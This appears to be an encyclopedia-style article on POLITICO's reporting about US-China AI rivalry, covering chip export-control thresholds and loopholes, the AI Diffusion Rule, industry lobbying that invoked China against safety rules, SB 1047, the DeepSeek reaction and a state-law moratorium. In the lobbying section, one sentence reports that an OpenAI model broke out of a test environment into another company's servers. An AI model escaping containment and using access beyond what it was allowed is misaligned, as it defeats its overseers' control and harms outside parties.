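# POLITICO's coverage of US-China AI competition and chip export controls

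## POLITICO and the chip controls of 2022 to January 2025

POLITICO is an American news organisation that covers politics and public policy, mainly from Washington. Robert Allbritton, a banker and media executive, founded it in January 2007 with John Harris and Jim VandeHei, two journalists who had left *The Washington Post*. The German publisher Axel Springer bought it in October 2021 for more than $1 billion, and by the start of 2024 it employed about 1,100 people. Since 2022 it has covered the US government's attempt to keep advanced AI chips out of China, mainly through export controls. These are rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad, or that forbid the sale.

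Many of the people who write and contest those rules read POLITICO. Anyone can read its main site and its morning newsletter, Playbook, which had more than 100,000 daily readers by 2016, including lobbyists and senators. POLITICO Pro, a subscription service that began in 2010, sells detailed policy news to professionals at prices from the high four figures to the high six figures. In 2015 it brought in about half of the company's revenue. The federal government spent about $8 million on POLITICO subscriptions in the 2024 fiscal year. POLITICO's newsletters on technology and China have included China Watcher, on relations between Washington and Beijing, and Digital Future Daily, on the politics of new technology. It has also run a podcast, POLITICO Tech.

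### The race argument, and why the limit fell on chips

Officials defended the chip controls partly with the race argument, the claim that the US must stay ahead of China in AI and should judge policies by whether they help it do so. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, made an early form of this argument in September 2022. He called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI and described that lead as a national security imperative, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

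The legal texts rest on a narrower military case. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, made that case in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. Under this reasoning, an official has to ask whether a given chip would help the Chinese armed forces or the surveillance state. The race argument doesn't limit the controls in this way, since almost any commercial success by a Chinese AI company narrows the American lead.

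Both arguments led to controls on chips. Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips working together, and American companies, above all Nvidia and AMD, design the leading ones. Chips are also far easier to license than algorithms or researchers' knowledge, because they are physical objects with measurable speeds. BIS had a further reason to limit the chips themselves, since such a limit applies whatever the buyer intends. Its older controls on what Americans may do for foreign weapons programmes generally applied only when the American knew of the weapons use, and China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence industry, made that use hard to identify.

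### October 2022: two tests and the A800

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send certain chips to China, and BIS said it would presume against granting one. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip plants. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the package "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations".

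A chip came under the new licence requirement only if it met two conditions. Its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. Its computing power had to reach 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long. BIS gave the examples of 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits, both of which equal 4,800.

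Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, performed about 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Its score was therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold, and its links ran at the 600-gigabyte limit, so it needed a licence.

The rule had a loophole because it covered only chips that met both a computing-power condition and a link-speed condition. Nvidia produced a version for China, the A800, with the same computing power but slower links. It still scored 4,992, but its links were too slow to meet the second condition, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia designed its China chips around exactly this limit. The link-speed condition was reasonable, since chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, and slow links delay them. But the slower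 links proved too small a handicap. A year later BIS reported that some chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it.

### October 2023: a new measure

In October 2023 BIS removed the link-speed condition. The revised rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also gave the measure of computing power a name and a stricter definition, after companies complained that they could calculate the old number in several ways. Total processing performance (TPP) is:

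TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of "multiply-accumulate" steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic arithmetic of a neural network. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations in their specifications. The A100's advertised 312 trillion operations per second are therefore 156 trillion steps, and 2 × 156 × 16 again gives 4,992. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Exporters must also use the speed for ordinary "dense" calculations, not the higher figure that a chip can reach by skipping zeros.

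With a limit on TPP alone, buyers could still have evaded the controls by combining many small chips that each fell below it. BIS therefore added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 would meet the second condition if that area was about 270 square millimetres or less.

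BIS created a band below these limits in which exporters had to notify the government and wait up to 25 days to learn whether a sale could go ahead. The band covered data-centre chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The rule did not cover most consumer chips.

The arithmetic for four Nvidia chips, using the company's peak speeds for dense 16-bit calculations, runs as follows.

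| Chip | Trillion operations a second | TPP | On the 2022 tests | On the 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 312 | 4,992 | Meets both | Licence needed |
| A800 | about 312 | 4,992 | Fails on link speed | Licence needed |
| H20 | about 148 | 2,368 | Fails on computing power | Below every limit |
| H200 | about 989 | about 15,800 | Meets both | Licence needed |

The revision ended unrestricted sales of the A800, and Nvidia responded with the H20, an AI chip for China with computing power reduced to stay under the 2023 limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the notification band's threshold of 2,400. Its silicon covers more than 740 square millimetres, the minimum a chip with that TPP needs to keep its performance density below the 3.2 threshold. The H200, which the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to China, has a TPP nearly seven times as high. TPP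 measures only arithmetic, not how fast a chip can reach its memory. Memory speed matters a good deal when a trained model is answering users, so the H20 was more useful than its TPP suggests.

BIS also tried to close geographic gaps in the controls. It had learned from public reporting that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* announced a worldwide licence requirement for any buyer that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries through which chips might pass, though it would presume approval for most of them.

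Chinese companies could still rent time on controlled chips that someone else owned in a third country, without importing anything. BIS saw the problem in 2023 and asked cloud companies and others to comment on it. It did not issue a rule on remote access until November 2026. The rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026).

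### January 2025: a framework for the whole world

In its last week, the Biden administration extended chip controls from a list of restricted destinations to the whole world. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere, with exceptions for favoured buyers and uses, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risk, says the rule sorted countries into three tiers. The rule also controlled, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model.

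The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to deny adversaries the means to build advanced AI while keeping most AI data centres in the US and allied countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo defended the rule by telling reporters that the US led the world in AI and chip design and that "it's critical that we keep it that way" (Fortune, 2025). In a second Fortune article (2025), an analyst at the Center for European Policy Analysis called the rule a gamble that Donald Trump's incoming team would accept Biden's prescription for how to "beat China in the race to lead the world in AI".

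The gamble failed when the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, that it would rescind it and had told its staff not to enforce it. Nobody therefore learned how buyers would have evaded the rule. Its text left one clear gap, because the controls on weights covered only closed models and so did not apply to a developer that published its weights for anyone to download.

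The date of the rescission is less clear than most accounts suggest. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the department had only announced a plan to rescind the framework. On 12 May 2026, a year after the supposed rescission, the framework was still legally in force, though unenforced. It appears to have formally ended on 19 November 2026. Gayed's investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports a formal repeal with an exemption for US companies in five countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a matching rule that took effect that day, restored the earlier licence requirements and gave US-owned buyers in five countries the same exemption.

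The Trump administration gave the same goal for dropping the framework that Raimondo had given for issuing it. According to GAO, Commerce wanted to "maintain global AI dominance". The two administrations disagreed about whether the US keeps its lead by rationing its chips or by selling them so widely that other countries build on American technology. The race argument cannot settle that disagreement without estimates of how many chips would leak to China and how quickly rival suppliers would replace the American ones.

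### Officials, industry and POLITICO's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, responded cautiously at first. In an October 2022 statement collected in TechInsights' *SIA News Roundup*, it said it was assessing the impact and working with the government on compliance. The formal comments, which BIS summarised and answered in its 2023 revision, were more critical. One commenter said the first rule was so complex that only a small group of specialists could follow it, and expected smaller companies to give up lawful trade for fear of making a mistake. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation.

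Others wanted more consultation and a longer delay before new rules took effect. BIS had the stronger argument on this point, because six months' warning would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile the equipment and parts BIS meant to deny them.

BIS gave a weaker answer on substitution. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS said it shared the concern about controls the US imposes alone and promised to keep them narrow, but it gave no evidence that substitution would be slow. Much of the case for the controls depends on how fast substitution happens, and the issue returned in January 2025, when the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek led some to claim that the controls had proved useless. Nvidia opposed the AI Diffusion Rule as soon as the government announced it, according to Nextgov's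 *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

POLITICO treated the 2022 controls as a turning point in economic policy as well as a security measure. In December 2022 its trade reporter Gavin Bade published a long article on Biden's reversal of decades of China trade policy. In a passage quoted by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, Bade wrote that the White House and Congress were "quietly reshaping" the relationship with China through "the most aggressive American action yet to curtail Beijing's economic and military rise". In another passage, quoted in Political Wire's *Biden Reverses Decades of Chinese Trade Policy* (2022), he wrote that the measures "could ultimately do more to slow Chinese technological and economic development" than anything Trump had done in office, including his tariffs.

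"Quietly" is an odd word for a policy that Beijing had already publicly condemned. POLITICO had itself covered the condemnation. According to TechInsights' summary of that story, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the US of using export controls to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies". The hedged forecast about slowing China came when Nvidia was already offering the A800.

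Bade's article described the controls as a strategy to limit China's technological development as a whole, whereas the official BIS text cited military modernisation and surveillance. A year later, Raimondo still spoke of a "clear focus on military applications". Bade's description is closer to Sullivan's speech than to the rule, and the AI Diffusion Rule, with its worldwide licence requirements, later bore it out.

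## How lobbyists used China to argue against AI safety rules, 2023 and 2024

The Biden administration cited the race with China to justify export controls. By 2024 some technology companies were using the same argument to oppose limits on what they could build at home. POLITICO's Brendan Bordelon, who covers the industry's lobbying, described their effort in May 2024 in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*.

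### The campaign

Bordelon described "a loosely coordinated campaign" led by IBM and Meta that also included Nvidia, smaller AI startups, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They told lawmakers that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human survival, and that strict safety rules would "hand America's AI edge to China". Bordelon wrote that the lobbying had already "caused key lawmakers to back off some of their more worried rhetoric".

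The rules concerned frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. One proposal would have required developers to get a government licence for them, which would have threatened the companies in different ways. Meta and IBM let anyone download the weights of some of their models, and a licensing authority might have refused to allow this. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train large models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, which could less easily afford the cost of the paperwork than large companies.

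China was only one of the lobbyists' arguments. A 2024 Associated Press report on ABC News, *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, said their main goal was to persuade Washington that fears of AI were overblown and that the US need not copy the European Union's AI Act. "The constant theme is don't do what the EU has done," said Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who works on AI. The two warnings were easy to combine, with Europe as the example of overregulation and China as the country that would benefit from it.

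### Did lobbying change Lieu and Obernolte?

Bordelon's examples included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, the Republican chair and Democratic co-chair of the House task force on AI. Bordelon wrote that Lieu had been "freaked out" by frontier models in 2023 and had called for regulation, but now doubted that Congress needed to crack down on them. "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm," Lieu told POLITICO.

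Lieu (2023), in *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, worried more broadly about AI "left unchecked and unregulated". His examples were a pile-up that a self-driving Tesla apparently caused, biased facial recognition, deepfakes and radicalisation on social media. He wanted a dedicated agency but thought Congress would reject one, so he proposed a commission to recommend what the agency should regulate. *Congressman Ted Lieu* (Selvin, 2023) reported that he was still promoting the commission that autumn, along with a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own. He had wanted Congress to study the problem first, so asking what the threat is doesn't mean he had changed sides. Still, his tone had cooled by 2024, when he wanted others to make the case, whereas in 2023 he had taken the need for an agency as given.

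Obernolte is an even weaker example, because his scepticism did not come from IBM. Bordelon reported that after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Obernolte said more lawmakers were questioning whether advanced AI was so dangerous. Obernolte called licensing "the wrong path" and said the real risks did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world". He had been using that line for at least a year. A *Washington Post* profile from May 2023, carried by the Press Herald, noted that he had said it "many times" and already opposed handing AI to a new agency. *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI* (Obernolte, 2023), which he wrote that month, also mentions the robots.

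His remark about his colleagues is better evidence of a shift. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, made a similar one, telling POLITICO that the more people learned about these models, "the more comfortable they are" with the steps the government had already taken. Both men attributed the change to learning, but lobbyists did much of the teaching. Craig Albright of The Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, told the AP that educating Congress was "the primary thing that we do". To separate the effect of lobbying from that of ordinary reflection, one would need to compare the dates of meetings with the dates of statements, or compare these lawmakers with others whom the lobbyists never met.

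Lobbyists cited the absence of any AI law as proof of their success, but this is weak evidence because Congress had also failed for years to pass a general data privacy law.

The two men's later actions suggest a different explanation, that they wanted to see harm from AI before restricting it, as Lieu had said in 2024. The task force, 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, recommended regulating AI sector by sector in its December 2024 report, according to the Ripon Society (2025). Lieu (2025) wrote that it had not discussed general-purpose AI agents because they "weren't really a thing yet". By August 2026, after an OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and into another company's servers, Lieu was promoting a bill to let the government order a dangerous model shut down (*AI is already too powerful*, 2026). Obernolte had by then sponsored a bill requiring independent audits and incident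 reports from the largest developers, which his office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). They backed these bills even though AI lobbying had grown a great deal in the meantime.

### The argument, step by step

The lobbyists' case against safety rules has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The American lead over China in AI matters.
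2. Safety rules slow American developers.
3. China's developers don't have to follow those rules.
4. So the rules cost the US its lead.

Lieu and Obernolte both said while promoting their 2026 bills that the US lead over China in AI matters. Why it matters depends on which danger is greatest. If it is a Chinese military with better AI, the US might reasonably accept some risk of accidents to stay ahead. But if the main danger is that developers lose control of their own systems, an American system could do the damage as easily as a Chinese one. In that case, the lead is valuable mainly because it gives the US time to be careful, and the US gains little from it if it uses none of that time.

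Some rules slow developers more than others. A licensing rule can hold up a model until officials approve it, while a duty to report incidents takes staff time but delays no training run. In an interview republished by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu said of his shutdown bill, "We don't slow down how they build their models," and compared it to the brakes that let a car go fast. The comparison is slightly too favourable, since drivers control their own brakes and under the bill the government could apply them. Still, the bill would have little effect on a developer until something went badly wrong.

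People who favoured regulation disagreed about which companies it would hurt. In an October 2023 POLITICO article by Bordelon, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, replied that limits on who may build risky AI would entrench those same companies. Neither outcome would obviously help China, and in the second the companies that held the American lead would keep their position at home.

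American rules don't bind developers in China, but Beijing has rules of its own. In October 2023 Chinese authorities published a draft that would have required companies to sample 4,000 items from every training database and reject any database in which more than 5% was "illegal and negative information" (Matsakis, 2023, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*). Much of the draft concerned censorship, so it would do little to prevent an accident with a powerful model. But complying with it would take up Chinese developers' time, which the lobbyists' argument leaves out.

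The conclusion also depends on the size of the American lead and on what a rule slows down. Suppose American developers are twelve months ahead and both countries would otherwise advance at the same pace. A rule that holds every release for two months of testing would cut the lead to ten months, and it would stay there. A rule that slows American research by 10% would shrink the lead by a tenth of a month every month, eliminating it in ten years. If the lead were only three months, the same slowdown would eliminate it in two and a half years. The argument gets stronger as China catches up, and it is much stronger against rules that slow research than against rules that delay a release.

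Safety advocates can also cite chip controls in reply. America's lead depends on China's speed as well as its own, so controls that set Chinese developers back by three months would more than offset a two-month delay for testing. Some of the new policy groups that Matsakis described wanted limits on advanced models, and some wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China. This argument holds only if the controls slow China, and the A800 showed how easily a loophole can weaken them. American companies would also have to spend the extra time on safety, which they have little reason to do if no rule requires it.

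Nvidia's position is the hardest to reconcile with the argument that the US lead over China is too important to allow safety requirements. If the lead matters that much, it should also count against selling China the chips it needs to catch up. Nvidia has argued that wide sales keep other countries dependent on American technology. *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House*, a 2025 BusinessWorld column, instead called China "a useful bogeyman until Big Tech is interested in selling Beijing its wares".

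### SB 1047

In California the dispute was over SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In its final form the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, OpenAI made a version of the race argument, saying that the bill would slow innovation and that federal rules would better protect the American lead.

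The premise that safety rules slow developers is fairly weak for this bill. Its cost threshold left out nearly every startup, and a company that spends $100 million on training can afford to write a safety plan. The threat of lawsuits was a more serious burden, particularly for a company like Meta that publishes its model weights and can't control what others do with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of whether people were using them in high-risk settings.

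### How many lobbyists

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants AI regulated, has counted the people lobbying on AI. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) gives its latest figures.

| Year | People who lobbied on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

Public Citizen searched the disclosure forms that lobbyists file with the House of Representatives for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. A lobbyist who mentioned one of these topics once in a year counts the same as one who worked on little else. Public Citizen also counts each pairing of a client with a lobbyist, which gives larger numbers. Its earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, found 3,410 pairings and 2,136 individuals in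 2023. The number of individuals is slightly below the figure in the table because the earlier search left out data centres.

The counts come from word searches, so some of the growth probably reflects wider use of the term "AI" rather than more lobbying. Fergus Argyll, an online commenter, suggested that everyone simply started "putting the word AI everywhere in 2023". The counts also don't measure the campaign that Bordelon described. The technology industry accounted for only about 20% of the 2023 pairings, according to Public Citizen, and a hospital group that lobbies on medical software may have no view on frontier models or China. Figures for the campaign's own members give a better idea of its size. In 2025 Meta had 55 lobbyists who worked on AI among other issues, Andreessen Horowitz 42, IBM 41 and Nvidia 28.

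### Industry money and safety money

Seven months before the article on IBM and Meta, Bordelon wrote about influence from the other side. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised his October 2023 findings. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation, including Young, each had one. Bordelon tied the fellows to "a powerful influence network" that pressed Washington to focus on long-term risks. Critics feared this would distract Congress from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms".

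Some supporters of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of this funding, accused Bordelon of treating corporate lobbying as normal and philanthropy as sinister. They had some grounds for complaint. The fellowships were legal under a 1970 law, and there were only a dozen or so fellows, compared with more than 2,000 lobbyists. POLITICO's technology podcast also devoted an episode to the "motives and ethics" of one of the movement's biggest players in Washington.

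The May 2024 article doesn't support the charge, however. Bordelon called the companies' effort an "influence web", close to the phrase he had used for the philanthropists, and named the billionaire involved. He attributed the warning about China to the lobbyists and didn't endorse it. In November 2023, he and Hailey Fuchs had also published a POLITICO article on industry lobbying, "AI Policy Yields a Goldmine for Lobbyists". The fellows arguably deserve closer scrutiny too, since a lobbyist has to register and name clients, while a fellow works inside the office that writes the bill. Even so, Young had one of these fellows in 2023 and was defending the government's existing steps by the following spring, so the fellowships can't have caused much alarm in his office.

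Research on AI news offers only indirect evidence on whether POLITICO's interest in the race is unusual. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier studies, cites a 2019 analysis of 399 articles in *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*, which found that productivity and profit was the dominant theme, and a 2024 study of Chinese state-aligned media, which found plenty of national pride and almost no mention of risk. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news stressed caution about AI more than innovation or collaboration, and linked this to a general negativity in the region's news. None of these results measures how often reporters describe AI as a race with China, and a story warning that America is about to lose its lead could also count as cautious. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) mentions that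 talk of a race may lead developers to neglect safety precautions, but did not test the idea.

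## The reaction to DeepSeek and the push for lighter rules, from January 2025

Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January 2025 (Mok, *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*). Investors were reacting to R1, a model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek that seemed to match the best American models for far less money. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers. Christine Mui explained in POLITICO's Digital Future Daily the same day that R1 also alarmed officials because it had appeared "despite consistent, bipartisan efforts to stifle AI progress in China" (*What's behind the DeepSeek freakout?*, 2025).

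### What R1 could do and what it cost

Mui wrote that R1 had matched and in some cases beaten OpenAI's o1 "at a tiny fraction of the cost". The performance claim is accurate. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives scores for both models on ten tests, and each model leads on five. R1 barely led on a high-school mathematics competition (79.8% against 79.2%). o1 led more clearly on factual questions (47.0% against 30.1%) and on one code-editing test (61.7% against 53.3%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from China.

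The cost needs more care. Mui reported DeepSeek's claim that it had trained "one of its latest models" for $5.6 million, and added that American industry insiders disputed the figure. The model in question was V3, the general-purpose model on which DeepSeek built R1. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company had calculated the cost like this:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

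A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, and the $2 is an assumed rental price. The sum covers only the official training of V3. It excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and experiments with designs and data. Turning V3's base model into R1 took another 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same price, which brings the total to about $5.9 million.

Mui argued that V3 would be a bargain "even at 100 times that cost", comparing it with the $65 billion Meta planned to spend on AI in a year and with Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project Trump had endorsed. But those sums pay for data centres that will train many models and serve users for years. A better comparison is with another training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model of similar or lower ability, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips.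 At $2 an hour, that is about $62 million, eleven times V3's stated cost. At 100 times that stated cost, V3 would have been nine times as expensive as Meta's model.

An elevenfold saving is still large, and DeepSeek achieved it with the H800, a chip with slow links to other chips that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, as it could the A800. V3 is therefore poor evidence about the stricter 2023 limits and better evidence about the 2022 rule, which had relied on slow links as the handicap. DeepSeek's engineers described arranging the training so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them, which hid most of the delay.

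### The lessons people drew

Mui saw that technology companies had conflicting interests. Most of them disliked export controls, which cost them sales in China, and many would be glad if DeepSeek showed that the controls were pointless. But fear of China had also brought them policies they wanted, including lighter AI rules and faster construction permits. If R1 proved that Washington's strategy had failed, they might lose those policies too.

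Few of the people Mui cited changed their minds. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm had lobbied against safety rules the year before, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the US in 1957. Mui thought this would strengthen the requests American AI companies were already making. OpenAI wanted the government to invest in AI infrastructure, and Anthropic wanted tighter restrictions on China. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI.

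Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow from R1. The Biden order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. R1 showed that a Chinese company was close behind, but not that the order had slowed anyone down. OpenAI had released o1 while the order was in force. To support his claim, Sacks would have needed an example of an American model that the order had delayed.

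Four days after Mui's newsletter, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, predicted more arguments of this kind, saying that some people would seize on DeepSeek as a reason for "eliminating domestic oversight" (Wheeler, 2025). Mui had thought it too early to say how Congress would respond, but noted that China hawks, the officials and lawmakers who favour strict limits on China's access to US technology, had called for a crackdown after Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese chip in 2023. The law firm Mintz (2025) found that members of both parties were asking for tougher limits within days. Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the House task force on AI, instead said, "Companies need clarity as soon as possible."

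Lobbyists on other issues also invoked China. The newsletter's advertiser, Spectrum for the Future, wants wireless companies to share radio frequencies. It accused the three big American mobile carriers of embracing the Chinese government's "playbook" because they preferred exclusive licences. Nothing suggests that the advertisement affected Mui's reporting, which doesn't mention spectrum.

### Allen's defence of the controls

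Gregory Allen of CSIS, who had written the think tank's report calling the 2022 controls a landmark, gave the newsletter's main defence of export controls. He said DeepSeek had found a way to "extract more IQ points per chip", and that American companies could use the same methods on far more chips. In Mui's summary, this would give the US a much greater advantage.

To judge the argument with numbers, suppose the US has 100 chips and China has 20, and each chip produces one unit of useful computing. Suppose DeepSeek's methods then raise that to ten units. The last row of the table shows a world without export controls, in which China has 60 chips but there is less reason to economise, so the gain is only fourfold.

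| Case | US units | Chinese units | Ratio, US to China | US lead in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 | 80 |
| Both countries gain tenfold | 1,000 | 200 | 5 to 1 | 800 |
| Only China gains tenfold | 100 | 200 | 1 to 2 | −100 |
| No controls, both gain fourfold | 400 | 240 | 1.7 to 1 | 160 |

If both countries adopt the gain, the ratio stays at five to one and the American lead grows from 80 units to 800. Allen's arithmetic is right, but whether this gives the US a "far greater" advantage depends on how computing power turns into ability. AI developers have generally found that each further step in ability requires multiplying the computing power, not adding a fixed amount. On that pattern, the American advantage would stay the same because it depends on the ratio.

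The argument also assumes that American companies copy the methods quickly, that the methods work as well on large numbers of chips as on small ones, and that the controls keep China's share of chips low. The first assumption was reasonable, since DeepSeek had published its methods and model weights. On the second, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* distinguishes advances that depend on large amounts of computing power from those that don't. Advances that do would favour the US more than Allen's arithmetic implies.

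The US lead may also be the wrong thing to measure. If some dangerous military use of AI needs 150 units, neither country could manage it before the efficiency gain, but both could afterwards. BIS had justified the chip controls by what AI would let the Chinese armed forces do. By that standard, the gain makes the controls less effective even if the US stays five times ahead.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and argued that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI. Its reasoning was that "scarcity fosters innovation", meaning that engineers who can't get more chips learn to do more with the ones they have. DeepSeek's work on slow links fits this explanation well. But for the controls to help China, scarcity has to raise efficiency by more than it reduces the supply of chips. In the table, the controls cut China's chips to a third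 but make its efficiency gain only two and a half times as large, so China ends up with 200 units instead of 240. If scarcity had produced a sixteenfold gain, China would have had 320 units and the controls would have backfired in absolute terms. Even then, the US would stay five times ahead if it copied the methods.

The Brookings case is strongest where Chinese companies keep their methods secret or American companies are slow to adopt them. DeepSeek's chief executive gave some evidence against the Brookings case. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". But a company can be both inventive and short of chips, and nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with more.

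Brookings concluded that the US should rely on domestic investment and "an innovation-friendly AI regulatory climate". The evidence about chips does little to support the advice on regulation, because none of it concerns safety rules. Brookings disclosed that its donors include Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and said that donations had not influenced the findings.

Allen also made a weaker claim to Mui, that DeepSeek had timed its release to persuade a new administration that export controls had failed. R1 did come out around Trump's inauguration, but DeepSeek had already published V3 and its low cost in December. Apart from the timing, Allen's evidence was that Huawei had similarly released its phone while Biden's commerce secretary was visiting China.

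### How far behind was DeepSeek?

Mui also quoted Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, who said on POLITICO's technology podcast that China had moved faster than expected but that "it's still going to be difficult for them to compete in the years ahead". CNAS's *Why Everyone Is Talking About China's DeepSeek* (2025) described the interview as partly about whether China was winning the AI race.

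When he made it, the gap was small. R1 matched a version of o1 from the previous month, but OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024, so DeepSeek was one to four months behind on the tests where the two models were level.

Drexel's forecast is hard to test. He might have meant that Chinese companies would not take the lead, or that they would struggle to stay near the frontier. One close result in January 2025 is not enough to settle either claim. The size of the gap also doesn't show what the controls achieved, because nobody knows how close China would have come with unlimited chips.

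If Chinese AI is only a few months behind American AI, the argument that regulation could let China win the race is stronger, but mainly against rules that slow research. In 2025, supporters of the argument used it against state AI laws of every kind.

### The state-law moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a moratorium that would have barred states from making or enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, pushed for it in the Senate.

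Cruz relied heavily on the argument that the US was in a race with China. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that if the US lost, "the Chinese communists will have the dominant economic position for the next generation". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, one supporter complained that separate state rules were holding the US back in the "global AI race against China".

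Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), his version let states draw on a $500 million AI infrastructure fund only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that a loophole put all $42 billion of a federal broadband programme at risk. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cited a POLITICO report that the Senate parliamentarian, who rules on what a reconciliation bill may include, had asked the committee to clarify which sum was at stake.

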